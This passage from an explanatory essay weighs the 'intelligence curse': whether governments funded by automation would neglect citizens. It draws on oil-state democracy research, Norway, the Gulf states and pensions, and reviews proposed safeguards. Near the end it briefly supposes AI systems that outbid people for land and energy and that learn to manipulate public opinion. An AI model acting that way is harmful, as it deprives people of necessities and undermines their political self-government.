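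These victories support Jedlička's argument for the years before full automation, but the strikers won because their employers still needed them. A dockworkers' strike would have little effect on a port that robots could run, so protesters after full automation would have to rely on votes, sympathy or disruption.

### The evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest existing case of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their people much. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. Ross's 2013 review of later research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

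Comparing countries at a single point in time can mislead, because oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own pasts, using records that go back to 1800. They measured democracy with the Polity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They first plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

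Haber and Menaldo also analysed data from 163 countries statistically, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy the following year. They concluded there was no resource curse.

In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record contains little information about oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

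Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold.

They also found a flaw in the country histories. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a curse. But countries without oil moved further and faster towards democracy, so oil may still have slowed the oil states' progress. Lall later corrected for gaps in the data and also found that oil worked against democracy only after the nationalisations.

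Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, though the effect they found is modest and its size is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the effect of oil began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries. Andersen and Ross think the true effect is larger, because their estimate includes democracies, where other studies find that oil has no effect on average. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

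The timing nevertheless fits the intelligence curse. Oil began to hold back democracy when governments gained control of the profits, and taxes on AI companies or public ownership of machines would give governments similar control over the profits of automation. A government that replaced its wage taxes in this way would therefore be in a similar position to the oil states after the 1970s.

But the oil evidence is mostly about why dictatorships survive, while many of the countries that lead in AI are democracies. It also concerns oil more than other minerals, which makes the Democratic Republic of the Congo a weaker example than Drago and Laine suggest. Nearly three quarters of people there lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's vast mineral deposits, but decades of war also help to explain this poverty.

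Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor autocracies in the early 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

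Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would help people in an automated state, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear from them.

The Gulf states also show that whom a government rewards depends on citizenship, family ties and the ruler's need for loyal supporters, as well as productivity. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work in private companies, but they have few political rights and can rarely become citizens. Citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive generous benefits and secure government jobs.

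### Why Norway did better

Norway found large oil deposits in 1969 and became richer without becoming less democratic. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It already had capable and largely honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

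This suggests that the order of reforms matters. If a parliament writes the rules for oil money before the money arrives, it can debate them before any powerful group depends on that money. Later, the people who control the money can use it to block any rule that would limit them. Irwin and colleagues likewise argue that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

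Established democracies would start much closer to Norway's position than to Equatorial Guinea's. They already have courts, elections and tax offices, so their main task would be to keep these institutions working as production is automated. They might have less time than Norway, which made the first deposit in its oil fund 27 years after the discovery of oil.

Norway has also always needed its people. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, according to Drago and Laine, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians work, run businesses and spend their wages. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a large oil income while it relies on its citizens, but much weaker evidence about a democracy that no longer relies on them.

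Drago and Laine suggest that one warning sign would be tax revenue coming to resemble Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, with most people paying little of it. The share paid by companies is a poor measure by itself, since Chile relies on corporate income tax about twice as heavily as the average OECD country and remains a democracy. Chile's companies still need workers and customers, so a better sign would be company profits growing while wages and consumer spending fall.

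### What might keep governments generous

Drago and Laine's argument already includes votes in its first step, and people do not have to be productive to vote. A politician who promised to abolish the public's only income would probably lose. If nine voters in ten lived on payments from the government, they could form a larger bloc than any group of voters today.

Legal rights depend on the willingness of those who control armed force to respect them. In 1870 an amendment to the US constitution barred states from denying people the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, state governments took away their votes through violence, literacy tests and taxes on voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904.

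Southern landowners still depended heavily on Black workers at the time, so economic usefulness did not protect their right to vote either. Force mattered more, and so did the rest of the country's willingness to use it. Voters would have no protection against a ruler who ignored an election if his soldiers could not refuse orders.

Elections could also continue but no longer give people much say in how they are governed. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what existing laws mean. People would still elect these politicians, who would decide less and less themselves.

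Officials also act on their beliefs. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, even though compensating slave owners cost £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Enslaved people had no votes in Britain, and their labour was profitable. Moral campaigning was a major cause, but a large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had also made keeping slavery look more dangerous.

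Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but expect competition between states to wear that resistance down, because a kind government that fell far behind a ruthless rival might not survive. They cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with the best weapons, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of men, and power spread out again.

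The effect of competition depends on how much it costs a government to support its people. In the growth model used earlier for military spending, an economy that spends nothing on its people grows by 70% a year, and each unit it spends on them reduces the next year's output by 0.8 units. The table compares an economy whose government gives its people a fixed 65 units a year, roughly what households consume when output is 100, with a rival that starts at the same size and gives its people nothing.

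| Output when the payments begin | Payments as a share of output in the first year | Eventual size compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 26% |
| 200 | 32.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 93% |

Once output has grown tenfold, a country could keep everyone at today's living standard and end up with an economy only 7% smaller than that of a rival that spent nothing on its citizens. Competition would then give it little reason to abandon its people. But if it began the same payments before that growth, it would be left with about a quarter of the rival's output. If people instead wanted a constant share of the growing economy, paying them 6.5% of output every year would leave the country's economy a little over half the size of its rival's after 20 years.

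This is a strong reply to the claim that competition would force governments to abandon their citizens for good. But a ruler can refuse to support citizens even when doing so is cheap, as Equatorial Guinea's has shown. Drago and Laine add that greed and rivalry don't stop at any particular level of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some necessities might not become cheap, because AI systems could outbid people for land and energy.

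Pensioners are the most familiar example of people who have influence without working. In almost every year since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. Politicians of several parties have defended this rule because pensioners vote in large numbers.

But pensioners have allies that a population without work would lack. Younger workers support pensions because they expect to receive them, and many people think pensioners have earned their payments through past work. A government also needs enough money to pay. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after its debt crisis began in 2009, even though pensioners could still vote. Pensioners are therefore good evidence that voters can protect an income they no longer work for, but only while elections matter and the government can afford the payments.

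### Protecting people before they lose their leverage

Drago and Laine suggest constitutional rules that would require the government to meet everyone's basic needs, or a public fund that had to pay citizens a set percentage of its income. The wording would matter because the government could decide what counts as a basic need, whereas a right to 20% of the fund's income would grow with the fund. A constitutional right would also be harder to cut than Alaska's dividend, which the state can reduce through its normal budget.

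A constitution still needs people who will enforce it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed free speech and secret ballots, but neither guarantee restrained Stalin. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about redistribution also applies here, because people would rely even more on the state that paid them. A constitutional claim to revenue would probably work best where courts and elections already limit the government.

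Ownership gives people a claim that does not depend on each year's budget. While employers and governments still need people, those people could bargain for shares in automated companies on better terms than they could later. Drago and Laine also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, and to do so before companies have a strong reason to oppose the ban.

Wide ownership may not last. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Rules against selling could prevent this, but a government strong enough to enforce them could also change them. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to industrialists.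 People who own today's valuable assets may likewise lose influence if growth makes other assets more important.

Drago and Laine's third remedy is AI that makes individuals more capable. At first this would mean tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Later, people might each have an AI agent that modelled their judgement and preferences in detail and earned money for them. The government would tax that income, so it would again have a reason to want them to prosper.

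They hope that tools that assist workers could allow at least a few years for political reform, though they do not expect such tools to be a permanent solution. In April 2025 they noted that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. The wait may be shorter, because METR, the independent evaluator whose data they used, has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled faster since 2024 than over the longer trend.

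Personal agents would work only if people could afford good ones. Drago and Laine worry about AI that costs about $20,000 a year, which is cheap for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most individuals. A large company could also run thousands of agents for every one a household could afford. If an agent no longer needed its owner's knowledge, the owner would receive its earnings only because the law entitled them to. The government could change that law and tax the agent directly.

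AI could also strengthen citizens' political power. Drago and Laine, like Kulveit and colleagues, propose AI delegates that would represent a person's views in far more detail than a vote every few years. Drago and Laine also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president whose AI systems acted within hours could otherwise act unchecked while judges took months to rule. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government more responsive to public opinion would also be more exposed to AI systems that had learned to change that opinion.

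Kulveit and colleagues expect most direct limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more valuable the work a law reserves for people, the more a company can gain by evading the law, and a country that gives up that value may fall behind one that does not. They want governments to agree on such limits internationally and to start measuring how many major business and government decisions AI already makes. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.
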